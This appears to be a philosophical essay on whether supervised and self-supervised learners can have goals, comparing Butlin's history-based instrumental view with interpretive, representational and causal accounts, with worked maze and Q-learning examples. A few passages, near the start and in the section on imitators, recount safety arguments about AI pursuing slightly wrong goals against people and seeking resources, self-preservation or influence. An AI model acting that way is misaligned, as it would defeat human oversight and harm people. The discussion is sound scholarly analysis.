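# Whether systems trained by supervised learning can have goals, and what notion of goal is needed

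## Training methods and the possible meanings of "goal"

Supervised learning trains computer systems on examples with known correct answers. Engineers give the system an input, such as a photograph, compare its output with the correct answer, and adjust the system to bring its output for that input closer to that answer. Spam filters, translation tools and image classifiers are built this way. Much of the training of the language models behind chatbots uses a closely related method, in which the model learns to predict text.

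Philosophers of artificial intelligence and researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether a system trained in this way can have goals. Some argue that it performs a task without aiming at anything, because training scores it only on how well its answer matches the given one, not on what its answer later causes. Others argue that the training does not settle the question, because having a goal depends on how a system behaves or on what goes on inside it. They disagree partly about facts and partly about the word "goal", which they use in at least four ways.

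Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* sets out the Misspecified Goal argument, which says that very intelligent systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will end up working against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds the concern that such systems may seek resources and their own preservation as means to their other goals. These arguments would not apply to a system that gives correct answers without pursuing anything by doing so, which is why some safety proposals rely on pure predictors. If training on correct answers can produce goals, that undermines those proposals.

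### How training works

The systems at issue are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that combines the numbers in an input with adjustable numbers, called weights, layer after layer, to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise or lower some measure of how well the network is doing. This measure is the training objective, usually called the loss when lower is better. The resulting network is the trained system.

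Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the supervised case as a search. The examples are pairs (x, y), where some unknown function f assigned each answer y to its input x, perhaps with some noise. A learning algorithm looks through a space of candidate functions for one, h, whose average loss over the N examples is as small as possible:

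(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

Here L measures the difference between the right answer and the candidate's answer. We hope h will also do well on new inputs of the same kind, but a candidate that fits the examples in too ad hoc a way will not. In this description, the algorithm does the searching, and the trained system is the candidate it finds.

Suppose that, in one training step, a classifier must label a photograph of a panda as "panda" or "not panda". The network computes a score s and converts it into a probability of "panda", p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s is about 0.85, the correct label gets a probability of about 0.7. A common loss for such outputs is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, which here is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The loss would be zero if that probability were 1, and about 2.3 if it were 0.1.

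The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It makes a gradient update by moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the score is p − 1, or −0.3, so raising the score lowers the loss. If the network's only weight were the score itself, an update with a step size of 1 would move the weight from 0.85 to 1.15, raising the probability of "panda" from 0.7 to about 0.76 and lowering the loss from 0.36 to about 0.28. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and are trained with far smaller steps, repeated over a great many examples.

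This loss does not depend on what anyone later does with the label. It is 0.36 whether a zookeeper acts on the label or nobody ever reads it.

### Four ways of training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) distinguishes supervised learning from reinforcement learning by whether the feedback specifies the correct output and whether the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Both questions can be asked of any training method.

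In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output, and the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1000 categories. After each photograph, the training procedure supplies the correct label. The photographs come from a fixed collection, so AlexNet's classification of one does not affect which comes next.

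The same two answers hold for self-supervised learning. The network has to predict one part of the data from another, typically the next word of a text from the words before it. The word that really comes next serves as the correct output, so nobody needs to label the data. A wrong guess does not enter the text, because the next prediction starts from the original words. A language model that has had only this training is a base model. When a base model writes a passage, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so its outputs affect its inputs, which they never did during training. Several disputes about language models concern how much this difference between training and use matters.

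Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the correct outputs are the recorded actions of some agent, such as a chess champion's moves. The positions come from the champion's recorded games, regardless of what the learner would have played, and the feedback for each position is the move the champion made. Imitation learning differs from other supervised learning in where the correct outputs come from, since the champion chose those moves for what they would lead to.

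Reinforcement learning differs on both points. The feedback is a reward, a number that measures how good the result was without specifying the best action. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal, where the phone shows the signal strength at the current spot but not which way to go. The system's outputs also affect its later inputs. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Its outputs are joystick actions, each of which alters the screen pixels it receives next as input, and its reward is the change in the score.

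Success in such a setting is a matter of whole episodes, meaning sequences of inputs and outputs that count together, and an action that earns nothing now may be the only route to a large score later. DQN copes with this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward likely to follow from action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

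where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Say that an action earns nothing at once and has an estimate of 2, but leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 10. With γ at 0.9 the formula gives 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, and the estimate for the first action goes up. Over many games, credit passes backwards from the reward to the actions that made it reachable. The worth of an output that lies in what it makes possible later is its instrumental value, and this procedure responds to it. The panda update does not.

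A system can learn from rewards even when its outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, for example, a system learns from rewards which of several levers pays best, but pulling a lever does not change the situation it faces next. Barto and Dietterich also observe that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement task by counting a small loss as a large reward. AlexNet retrained this way would still receive its photographs in an order that its outputs could not influence. Calling the training signal a "reward" therefore settles little by itself, and the effect of outputs on later inputs matters more to the question of goals.

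### The objective and the aims of the trained system

The loss is part of the training procedure, although people often say that a classifier's goal is to minimise its loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label, which is available to the training procedure but not to the classifier. After training there is usually no label and so no loss, but the classifier still turns photographs into probabilities. Training produces a set of weights that gave low loss on the examples. Whether those weights also amount to an aim of some kind, and whether that aim would be low loss, are further questions about the network.

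Evolution offers a familiar parallel, because the quantity that drove selection did not become the aim of the creatures it produced. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, company and sex, and who use contraception.

The same caution applies when the objective is a reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that networks trained by reinforcement will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. Another essay, *Models don't get reward*, describes the basic training loop, in which the network acts through a number of episodes, a reward function scores them, and a gradient update makes the well-scored actions more likely. In common designs, the network never observes the score. Commenters on that essay named exceptions, including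 Decision Transformers, a type of network that takes a reward figure as an input.

None of this shows that trained systems lack goals. A network might pursue the quantity it was trained on, something that correlated with that quantity in the training examples, or nothing at all, and we can't determine which from the training objective alone.

### Functions and goals

A feature's function, as the term is used here, is the effect for which selection or training kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A function sets a standard, since a heart can pump well or badly. But hardly anyone would say that the heart has the goal of circulating blood. Butlin concludes that being subject to a standard of success is necessary but not sufficient for having a goal.

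On Butlin's account, functions belong to traits and components, while goals belong to whole systems that interact with an environment. On this account, a system's goal also explains why it produces the outputs it does. Training kept AlexNet's weights because they produced correct labels, so AlexNet has the function of classifying images. Sceptics about goals in supervised learners accept this function but don't infer a goal from it. Others are drawn further because a classifier can be right or wrong, which makes it natural to say that it tries to be right. Whether that inference is justified depends on what a goal requires beyond a function, and there are four main proposals.

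### Four notions of goal

A system has a goal *by training history* if it learned to produce its outputs because of their instrumental value. This depends on its past training, which must have responded to what the outputs led to over an episode. On this notion, which Butlin defends, DQN has a goal and AlexNet does not, however good AlexNet becomes at its task.

A system has a goal *by interpretation* if ascribing the goal predicts or explains its behaviour well. The idea goes back to *True Believers*, in which the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He calls this method the intentional stance. Dennett rules out cases like a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is, because ascribing that goal gives a correct prediction but adds nothing to what we already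 knew about lecterns. *Math for AI safety* applies the same standard to software and finds talk of goals pointless for calculators and increasingly useful for AI agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) contains a more cautious version, on which the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one.

A system has a goal *by internal representation* if it has an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of means to that outcome. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, turn this into three tests for language models, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. The state must exist before the action begins, allow different means in different surroundings, and last throughout the action. Suppose, for example, that a model is about to write code and has the goal of checking whether a word is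 a palindrome. The same internal state should lead to suitable code in Python and, when moved into another program, to different but equally suitable code in C++.

A system has a goal *by causal adaptation* if it would behave differently in a world where its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues propose this notion and contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. The rock blocks a pipe because it happens to be exactly the right size, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

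### Goals about the next output and goals about the world

Under each of the four notions, goals can also differ in what they are about. A near goal concerns the system's next output, such as giving the correct label or the most likely next word. A distant goal concerns a later state of the world, such as winning a game or getting a customer to buy a ticket.

A near goal and a distant goal can be impossible to tell apart on a fixed body of text. A text predictor with the near goal of accuracy would give a high probability to whatever word is likely to come next. A predictor with the distant goal of making the world's texts easier to predict would do the same, and would have a reason to choose its outputs differently only once they began to influence later text. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the general difficulty with a mouse that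 runs towards a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and the run looks the same in each case.

A system with a near goal can still look ahead. Butlin imagines a language model that considers which words could follow each candidate before choosing one, and denies that this makes it an agent if it looks ahead only to predict the next word better. Some goals are between near and distant, such as the plan to write a palindrome check, which covers perhaps dozens of words of the model's own output and is complete when the code is written. The arguments about dangerous AI mostly depend on distant goals, so evidence that a supervised learner has some goal may not settle the safety question.

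### Where the notions disagree

Four simple systems show how far apart the notions can be.

| | By training history | By interpretation | By internal representation | By causal adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it never learned | Borderline | Doubtful: a set temperature, one means to it | No, unless its designers count as part of the system |
| Heart | No, a function only | No, its function predicts enough | No | No |
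| Image classifier | No | Adds little to its function | Its outputs alone do not show | No |
| Game-playing learner | Yes | Yes | Its outputs alone do not show | Not once its weights are fixed |

The thermostat is a standard example in this literature because it is a borderline case. Dennett accepts that one can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at a certain temperature, but he calls it a degenerate case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why it is borderline in terms of description length. The rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so simplicity doesn't favor either description. The criterion of causal adaptation gives a firmer answer. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in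 a cold room, whereas the designers would have built a different device if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

Dennett lists hearts among the things we can predict by assuming that they work as designed, and saying what a heart wants would not improve the prediction. Much the same seems true of an image classifier. If we already know that it labels pictures of pandas as pandas, adding that it wants to label them correctly yields no further prediction. Including the creation process, which allowed the thermostat to count as having a goal, does not obviously help here either. If AlexNet were retrained in a world where its labels had quite different effects, but with the same photographs and the same correct answers, the result would be the same network.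 Only the people who choose the answers could respond to the different effects.

Whether DQN, the game-playing learner, has a goal after engineers stop its training and fix its weights depends on the notion of goal used. If the joystick's left and right were then swapped, DQN would keep pressing as before and lose, so by causal adaptation it has no goal, although the training process that produced it does adapt. Butlin counts the same frozen system as an agent, since its outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to their consequences. On the interpretive notion, the freezing hardly matters. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a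 good deal.

An imitator is the most telling case for supervised learning. Engineers could record all the frozen DQN's moves and train a second network to reproduce them by supervised learning. If the copying succeeds, the two networks play alike, and an interpreter who attributes the goal of a high score to one must attribute it to the other. Butlin attributes it only to the original, because the copy's own training never depended on what a move made possible later. Researchers looking for internal representations might find them in both networks, in neither, or in only one.

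*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses noughts and crosses to show that two players who play identically in familiar conditions may play differently elsewhere. One player works out the best move each time from the rules. The other looks up its move in a table that lists a reply to every position. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first player then still makes the best moves, while the second loses to almost anyone. An imitator might turn out like either player, and its record on the games it copied would look the same in both cases.

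## The argument that goals come from a history of learning from consequences

Butlin concludes that the copied game-player lacks the original's goal. This follows from a general account of what it takes to act, which builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought can govern behaviour only in a system that has learned. Butlin agrees that learning is necessary but thinks this requirement admits too many systems, so adds a requirement about what the learning must respond to.

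### Dretske's three conditions

On Dretske's theory, an output of some type B is an action when three conditions hold:

1. Some internal state of the system, R, correlates with a feature of its environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few and finds them palatable, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. The connection depends on the correlation between that state and the pellets. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would mostly have brought the bird no food, and the habit would not have lasted.

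Dretske includes the third condition because he wants the content of a thought to matter to what the thought causes. A shouted word can wake a baby whatever the word means. By contrast, the correlation between the bird's visual state and pellets gives the state its content and helps explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske is therefore willing to say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and pecks because it thinks so.

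A trained AlexNet meets all three conditions. Photographs of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network, and it has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. Training preserved the weights that connect the pattern to the answer because the pattern went with pictures of pandas, which made the answer correct. So AlexNet acts, on Dretske's theory, whenever it labels a photograph. Butlin finds this implausible, since AlexNet pursues no goal, and concludes that the theory asks too little. (Dretske would not have welcomed the result either. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, on the ground that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.)

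This step relies on the judgement that AlexNet is not an agent, which not everyone will share. Someone who counts a classifier as a very simple agent can keep Dretske's theory unchanged. But the difference Butlin goes on to identify between two kinds of training exists whether or not we call the trained systems agents, and we can see it with simple arithmetic.

### A maze with two steps

Suppose a learner starts in a hallway with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to room A, where opening a box gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The right door gives a reward of 3 and leads to room B, where the box is empty. The learner can get a total of 11 by going left and only 3 by going right, even though the left door gives the smaller immediate reward.

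DQN's method, known as Q-learning, corrects its estimates by some fraction of the temporal-difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s′, a′) is here the estimate for the best action in the next room. Let the discount γ be 0.9, let the fraction be one half, and let every estimate start at zero. The learner tries the two doors in turn for four episodes, opening the box each time.

| Episode | Door | Error for the door | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Estimate for the box in A |
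|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Right | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 3 | Left | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 = 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Right | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

After two episodes, the right door has the higher estimate. In the third episode, the estimate for the left door jumps because the error now includes 4.5 from the box in room A. With enough episodes, the estimates settle at 10 for left (1 + 0.9 × 10) and 3 for right. The 4.5 could enter the calculation only because the learner had gone left and reached room A. If an engineer set γ to zero, that term would be zero, the estimates would settle at 1 and 3, and the learner would keep going right.

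A supervised learner given the maze would train on pairs such as (hallway, right), (room A, open) and (room B, open). The loss for the hallway compares the network's output only with the answer paired with the hallway. If that answer is "right", the network learns to go right. The 10 in room A cannot change this, because nothing in the pair shows which room comes next. Shuffling the pairs or deleting the one for room A would not change the loss for the hallway. Butlin points out that letting AlexNet's outputs affect its later inputs would not help by itself, because its learning method would still compare each output only with the correct answer for that input.

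If the answer paired with the hallway is "left", the network learns to go left, but whoever supplied the answer had already worked out that left was better.

*InftyThink+* (2026) contains a formal version of this point for language models that reason in stages, writing a summary of their reasoning from which they then continue. A summary of this kind has almost purely instrumental value, since its worth lies in the reasoning it makes possible. Supervised training on summaries written by another model raises the average log-probability of those summaries, and that quantity splits into two terms:

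−H(S | R, Q) − D(p_data ‖ p_model)

The first term measures how unpredictable the example summaries are, given the question and the reasoning so far, and depends only on the data. The second measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from those in the data. Neither measures whether the final answer is correct. The loss is therefore lowest when the model summarises exactly as the other model did, even if it needs different information to continue correctly.

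How far ahead the training signal reaches can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to choose among tools described in ordinary language. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the model learned to choose much as a full look-ahead planner would. When the reward came one step at a time, it chose much like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The difference remained when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions in ways the model had not seen. The result bears on the training horizon, which matters most to Butlin's argument. Because both versions learned from rewards, it does not directly compare learning from rewards with learning from correct answers.

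### The instrumental view

Butlin calls the resulting account of agency the "instrumental view". An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs are selective responses to its inputs, and they result from a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and it has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with an environment.

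A robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze produces instrumental outputs without having learned anything. AlexNet has learned, but its outputs are not instrumental. Combining learning and instrumental outputs in one machine would not be enough for a goal, since the learning itself has to favour outputs because of what they lead to.

Learning methods very different from Q-learning also qualify. R-Max keeps two tables, one of where each action leads and one of the reward each state brings, and adds up the rewards along every route for a fixed number of steps. In the maze, it would record that the left door leads to room A and that the box there is full. Monte Carlo control plays many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each choice, which here is 11 for left and 3 for right without discounting. It learns to choose left without representing where left leads.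 A program that calculates the best route from a complete map supplied by its engineers is not an agent on this view, because it has learned nothing. Systems that solve bandit problems are generally not agents on this view either.

### How selection can ground a function or a goal

Butlin links agency to goals through the theory of biological function. On the selected-effects theory, a heart gets its function from selection. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a broader theory in 1973, roughly that a thing has a function if it exists because of its effects. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the escaping gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak exists because of its effects, but hardly anyone would say it has a function.

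Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea instead of trying to repair the general formula. Shea names particular processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Shea groups these two because both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes under varied conditions.

Evolution and the training of a neural network share five elements: something whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. In evolution, the features are a population's traits, the environment sets the conditions each generation faces, the outputs are what the organisms do, and the feedback is how many offspring they leave. In training, the features are the network's weights. AlexNet and DQN both have all five elements, and the weights of both have functions.

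AlexNet and DQN differ in what their feedback contains and how it changes them. AlexNet's feedback is the correct label for the photograph it has just classified. DQN's feedback includes the next input as well as the reward, and the learning procedure uses the relation between them to make later reward more likely. We can explain why a certain weight exists in either system. Given how DQN learns, we can also say that it went left because doing so tends to lead to the larger reward. That explanation refers to a sequence of outputs, which only the whole system produces, so the goal belongs to the whole system.

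One might object that AlexNet's outputs can be explained in the same way, since it answers "panda" because that answer tends to be correct. Butlin's definition excludes this case by requiring good performance over an episode, but it is fair to ask why an episode could not be a single output. The best answer seems to be that having a goal involves means and ends. The learner goes left for the sake of something else, whereas AlexNet performs well just by giving correct answers, none of which is a means to another. On this view, a near goal of giving the correct next output is impossible by definition, and people who think a classifier has such a goal are using the word "goal" differently.

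Butlin adds that psychologists use a different notion of goal-directed behaviour, which they contrast with habit. They test for it by making an outcome less desirable. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a food and then comes to dislike that food, its pressing was goal-directed if it stops at once, and habitual if it stops only after pressing has led to the unwanted food a few times. The Q-learner in the maze would behave habitually. Suppose someone empties the box in room A, puts the learner directly into that room and lets it open the box several times. Its estimate for the box would fall, but its estimate for the left door would stay at 10 until it next went left. R-Max would change its route as soon as its table recorded the loss. Butlin counts both as having goals, so his notion requires little of what happens inside a system when it chooses.

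### The mimic, the frozen system and the text predictor

An optimal policy is a function from situations to actions, so anyone who knows it can write it out as a list of correct answers. For the maze, the list would contain (hallway, left) and (room A, open). Some people conclude that reinforcement learning is unnecessary for agency, since a supervised learner could be trained to do the same things. Butlin concedes that such a mimic goes left, in a sense, because of what left leads to, since that is why "left" is the answer on the list. But the mimic's learning process was not itself sensitive to the connection between going left and what it leads to. That connection helps to explain the mimic's behaviour only through its influence on the training data.

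If an engineer copied DQN's weights onto another computer, the duplicate would presumably keep its goal, because the original's history of rewards would still explain what the duplicate does. That history also explains what the mimic does, although it influenced the mimic through a list of recorded moves instead of a file of weights. Butlin can reply that the file carries over the states that rewards shaped, whereas the mimic's weights were shaped by training to match the list. This reply is coherent, but it makes the presence of a goal depend on how information about consequences reached the system, even when the same information arrived and has the same effects.

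Engineers often train a system to a certain level and then fix its weights. Butlin considers two definitions of agency that treat such a system differently. If an agent is anything that can learn from consequences, an untrained DQN is an agent and a frozen one is not. If an agent is anything that performs actions, and actions are outputs with the right kind of cause, a DQN becomes an agent only through training and remains one after its weights are fixed. Butlin prefers the second definition, partly because actions are what make agents interesting and partly because it lets a system's history set the standard for whether an action succeeds. On this view, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as past learning explains more of what it does.

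Reinforcement learning researchers have their own reasons to lean towards the opposite view. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as the search for a solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation. If adaptation is what matters, a frozen policy is a solution produced by an earlier learner. The criterion of causal adaptation leads to a similar conclusion, as the case of the swapped joystick directions showed.

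Base models are not agents on Butlin's account, for the same reason that AlexNet is not. Their outputs affect their inputs only when people use them to write passages, and skill at exploiting those effects would then be useful. In Butlin's view, a model can have this skill only if it was trained in a setting where its outputs affected its inputs, and it has some way of evaluating whole sequences.

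Beam search, a procedure common in machine translation, is a possible exception because it compares whole sentences before committing to a first word. Suppose one first word has a probability of 0.6 but its best continuation has only 0.3, while another has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9. The first sentence then has a probability of 0.18 and the second 0.36. A system that picks the most probable word at each step starts with the first word. If beam search keeps both candidates, it chooses the second because of what can follow it.

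Beam search looks like choosing a means to an end. Butlin replies that the system's output is the whole sentence, and that the system does not choose it for any effect on its future inputs. This reply depends largely on what we count as one output. If each word counts separately, the translator begins to resemble R-Max, which also combines learned knowledge with a search procedure that programmers wrote. But R-Max would still differ in learning from the results of its own actions, whereas the translator learned from sentences that other people wrote. The verdict on beam search can therefore stand, but this difference supports it better than the point about whole sentences does.

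Butlin also describes how a predictor could become part of an agent. A chatbot that was good at predicting people's replies could work out how each thing it might say would change the conversation. Next-word training doesn't teach it to evaluate the resulting conversations, but if it could do that and choose what to say accordingly, it would be taking instrumental actions.

### Whether history should decide

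Suppose that DQN and its mimic would play the same way in every game anyone could give them. Knowing which is which would then not help anyone predict what either will do next. Many people take this as a sign that the two cannot differ in their goals.

Butlin defends the historical account by arguing that we also want to know why a system does what it does, and that accounts based only on what happens in the moment have their own difficulties. Neither AlexNet nor DQN reasons much before producing an output, so an account that requires such reasoning would probably deny goals to both, while one that does not may grant goals to both. The historical account separates them, and groups DQN with planners such as R-Max, whose outputs have a similar explanation. This defence will persuade only people who already want to separate AlexNet from DQN. Someone who thinks a frozen DQN is a set of reflexes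 can accept that neither has a goal.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* comes closest to a published reply. Dung divides agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. For planning, Dung adopts Butlin's idea, so that a system has a minimal capacity to plan if it has a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. Goal-directedness, however, does not depend on training history. Following Dennett, Dung asks only whether attributing a goal helps to predict, understand or control the system, and concludes that sufficiently complex base models have the goal of predicting text accurately. On Dung's account, a self-supervised learner can therefore have a goal without the kind of history Butlin requires.

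Dung also argues that an account of agency should be neutral about origins, so that evolution, design and other processes could all produce agents. Butlin's view allows for both animals and machines, but it is not neutral about how a machine learned. Dung says we can find out whether a system can plan by looking at its algorithm, at its training, or at whether it consistently gives up minor short-term gains for long-term ones. Reinforcement training is then good evidence that a system can plan, but other evidence could also establish this. A mimic that reliably gave up the 3 for the 10 would therefore have some claim to being a planner. For Butlin, a history of learning from consequences is part of what it is to have a goal, so a mimic without that history has no goals, however well it plays.

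The standard test of views like Butlin's is the swampman, a thought experiment from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. The replica walks home, greets its friends and goes to the fridge when it is hungry. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that critics use the case against theories on which what a state represents depends on how selection or learning produced it. The swampman has no ancestors and no past, so if it has thoughts and purposes, those theories are wrong.

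Butlin accepts that the swampman is not an agent at first. Since Butlin also thinks that learners become agents gradually, the swampman would presumably become one before long, as it began to learn from what it did. Defenders of selected-effects functions already have to say something similar about a heart formed by chance, which would pump blood although no process had selected it for pumping. The position is therefore consistent, but it is easier to accept for hearts than for a replica that seems to be making itself a sandwich. Such cases are also more realistic for software than for people, because engineers can give a network any weights by any method. Those who hold a history-based account have to treat two files with identical contents differently if they were produced in different ways.

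Dennett raised a different difficulty for Dretske in 1991 by asking why learning must establish the link between a state and a behaviour when evolution or design could do so. Dretske answers with examples. A thermostat has a state that correlates with the cold and switches on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have a state that correlates with the season. It would be odd to say that thought governs either one. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests that agents need some independence from the knowledge that went into making them. Butlin admits that a full defence would take more, but grants Dretske the point in order to move on.

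This leaves a gap, because natural selection can also respond to instrumental value. A squirrel's instinct to bury nuts in autumn, for example, survives because it provides food in winter. Evolution therefore has the sensitivity that Butlin considers crucial, and the instinct fails to meet the definition only because it isn't learned. Butlin refers to a history of "learning or selection" in the opening pages but mentions only learning in the definition, and leaves the application to animals for later work.

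A history-based account could also require that the system have access to its own history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on a history they can access, a repertoire that can adapt, and an external environment. They conclude that language models do not yet qualify. A frozen DQN would probably not qualify either, since its past games shaped its weights but it cannot access those games or adapt further.

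### Whether a good mimic must reason as its model does

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, has raised an objection that applies even if history matters. To imitate an agent that pursues a goal in situations the training examples did not cover, a system has to work out what the agent would do there, and it is hard to see how it could do so without performing much the same computations. An imitator that can handle new situations therefore seems to have become goal-directed by learning to imitate, although one that cannot is more like a tool than an agent.

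In the maze, a mimic that has learned only "in the hallway, go left" can store the answer. But suppose it trains on thousands of mazes, each with its rewards written on the doors and boxes, and then has to match the agent it imitates in mazes it has never seen. It can't do this from memory or by choosing the door with the higher number. It will do well only if it somehow combines the reward at each door with what lies behind it, which is the comparison a planner makes.

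*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that most language agents (language models set up to carry out tasks) learn by supervised fine-tuning on experts' recorded actions, and that such agents are brittle in unfamiliar states. This brittleness suggests that many of them have not fully learned the expert's reasoning. It doesn't affect Dai's conditional claim, which concerns imitators that do generalise.

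A defender of Butlin can say that working out what an agent would do is different from sharing its aims. A novelist can work out how a thief would get into a house without wanting to steal anything. But the two are harder to separate in a mimic, because it does whatever it predicts the agent it imitates would do.

A better reply is that the two systems improve in different ways. A reinforcement learner improves by scoring higher, while an imitator improves by matching the model it copies more closely, mistakes included. If the model always overlooks a certain shortcut, a perfect imitator overlooks it too. This suggests that the imitator as a whole has matching as its standard, and that any planning it does serves that standard. If so, an imitator would be less dangerous than a system that pursued its model's goal with growing skill, but it could still seek money or influence in the ways its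 model does, and continue after the model had changed its mind.

An imitator that plans seems to satisfy only part of the instrumental view. It produces outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning. If it calculates where each door leads, information about which inputs follow which outputs also influences that process. But the view also requires that the process have the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over episodes. Training kept the imitator's weights because they matched the moves of the model it imitates, so their function seems to be matching those moves.

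But functions can be nested, with one serving another. Natural selection kept hearts because animals with them left more offspring, but the heart's function is to pump blood, since that is how it contributed. Similarly, training might keep a part of the imitator because it matched the model's moves by finding routes to high reward. Finding those routes would then be the part's function. A supervised learner could therefore acquire something very like a goal within Butlin's framework, though whether any actual network contains such a part depends on what its training produced.

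### Butlin's later work on language agents

Butlin has since moved some distance in this direction. The abstract of *The Agency in Language Agents*, listed on PhilPeople, addresses the doubt that language agents are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. In the argument set out in the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, an entity is now an agent if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if information about its goals leads it to change itself in ways that improve its chances of reaching them over several steps of interaction. Image classifiers still fail this test, as do systems whose useful behaviour comes entirely from their designers' knowledge.

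The revised criterion matters for language models because a system can modify itself without changing its weights. Many language models learn in context, picking up a task or a fact from the text they are given and responding differently for the rest of that text. According to the slides, Butlin now treats a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case, whereas in the 2022 paper a system with the same kind of training was plainly not an agent. The verdict now depends on whether the chatbot's in-context learning is systematic enough.

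Three other kinds of system fit this account of goals better. Chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on human judgements qualify, though their training usually covers a response to a single prompt instead of a whole conversation. The "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, 25 characters in a small virtual town, also qualify. For each character, a program stores memories, uses a language model to draw general lessons from them, and puts the character's goals into every prompt. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. The clearest case is Reflexion, a design in which a language agent evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluation in later ones. Generative agents and Reflexion can both learn from consequences through the notes they keep, without changing the language model's weights.

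Butlin still does not attribute desires to these systems, for a reason illustrated by the philosopher Warren Quinn's thought experiment about Radioman. Radioman has a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees nothing good in doing so and the urge is unconnected to his other concerns. This state functions like a goal, but it is odd to say that he has a reason to turn on radios. According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions for desire. A desire must figure in practical reasoning, and it must arise from processes that tend to make a creature's desires cohere, such as the frustration that leads people to give up incompatible aims. The characters in the virtual town fail the second condition because their designers gave them their goals.

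The first condition again raises the question about imitators. A language model's training gives it the main function of predicting the next word, and it would have to acquire practical reasoning as a sub-function. On Butlin's later view, a model meets this condition only if training has given it the sub-function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that promote that goal.

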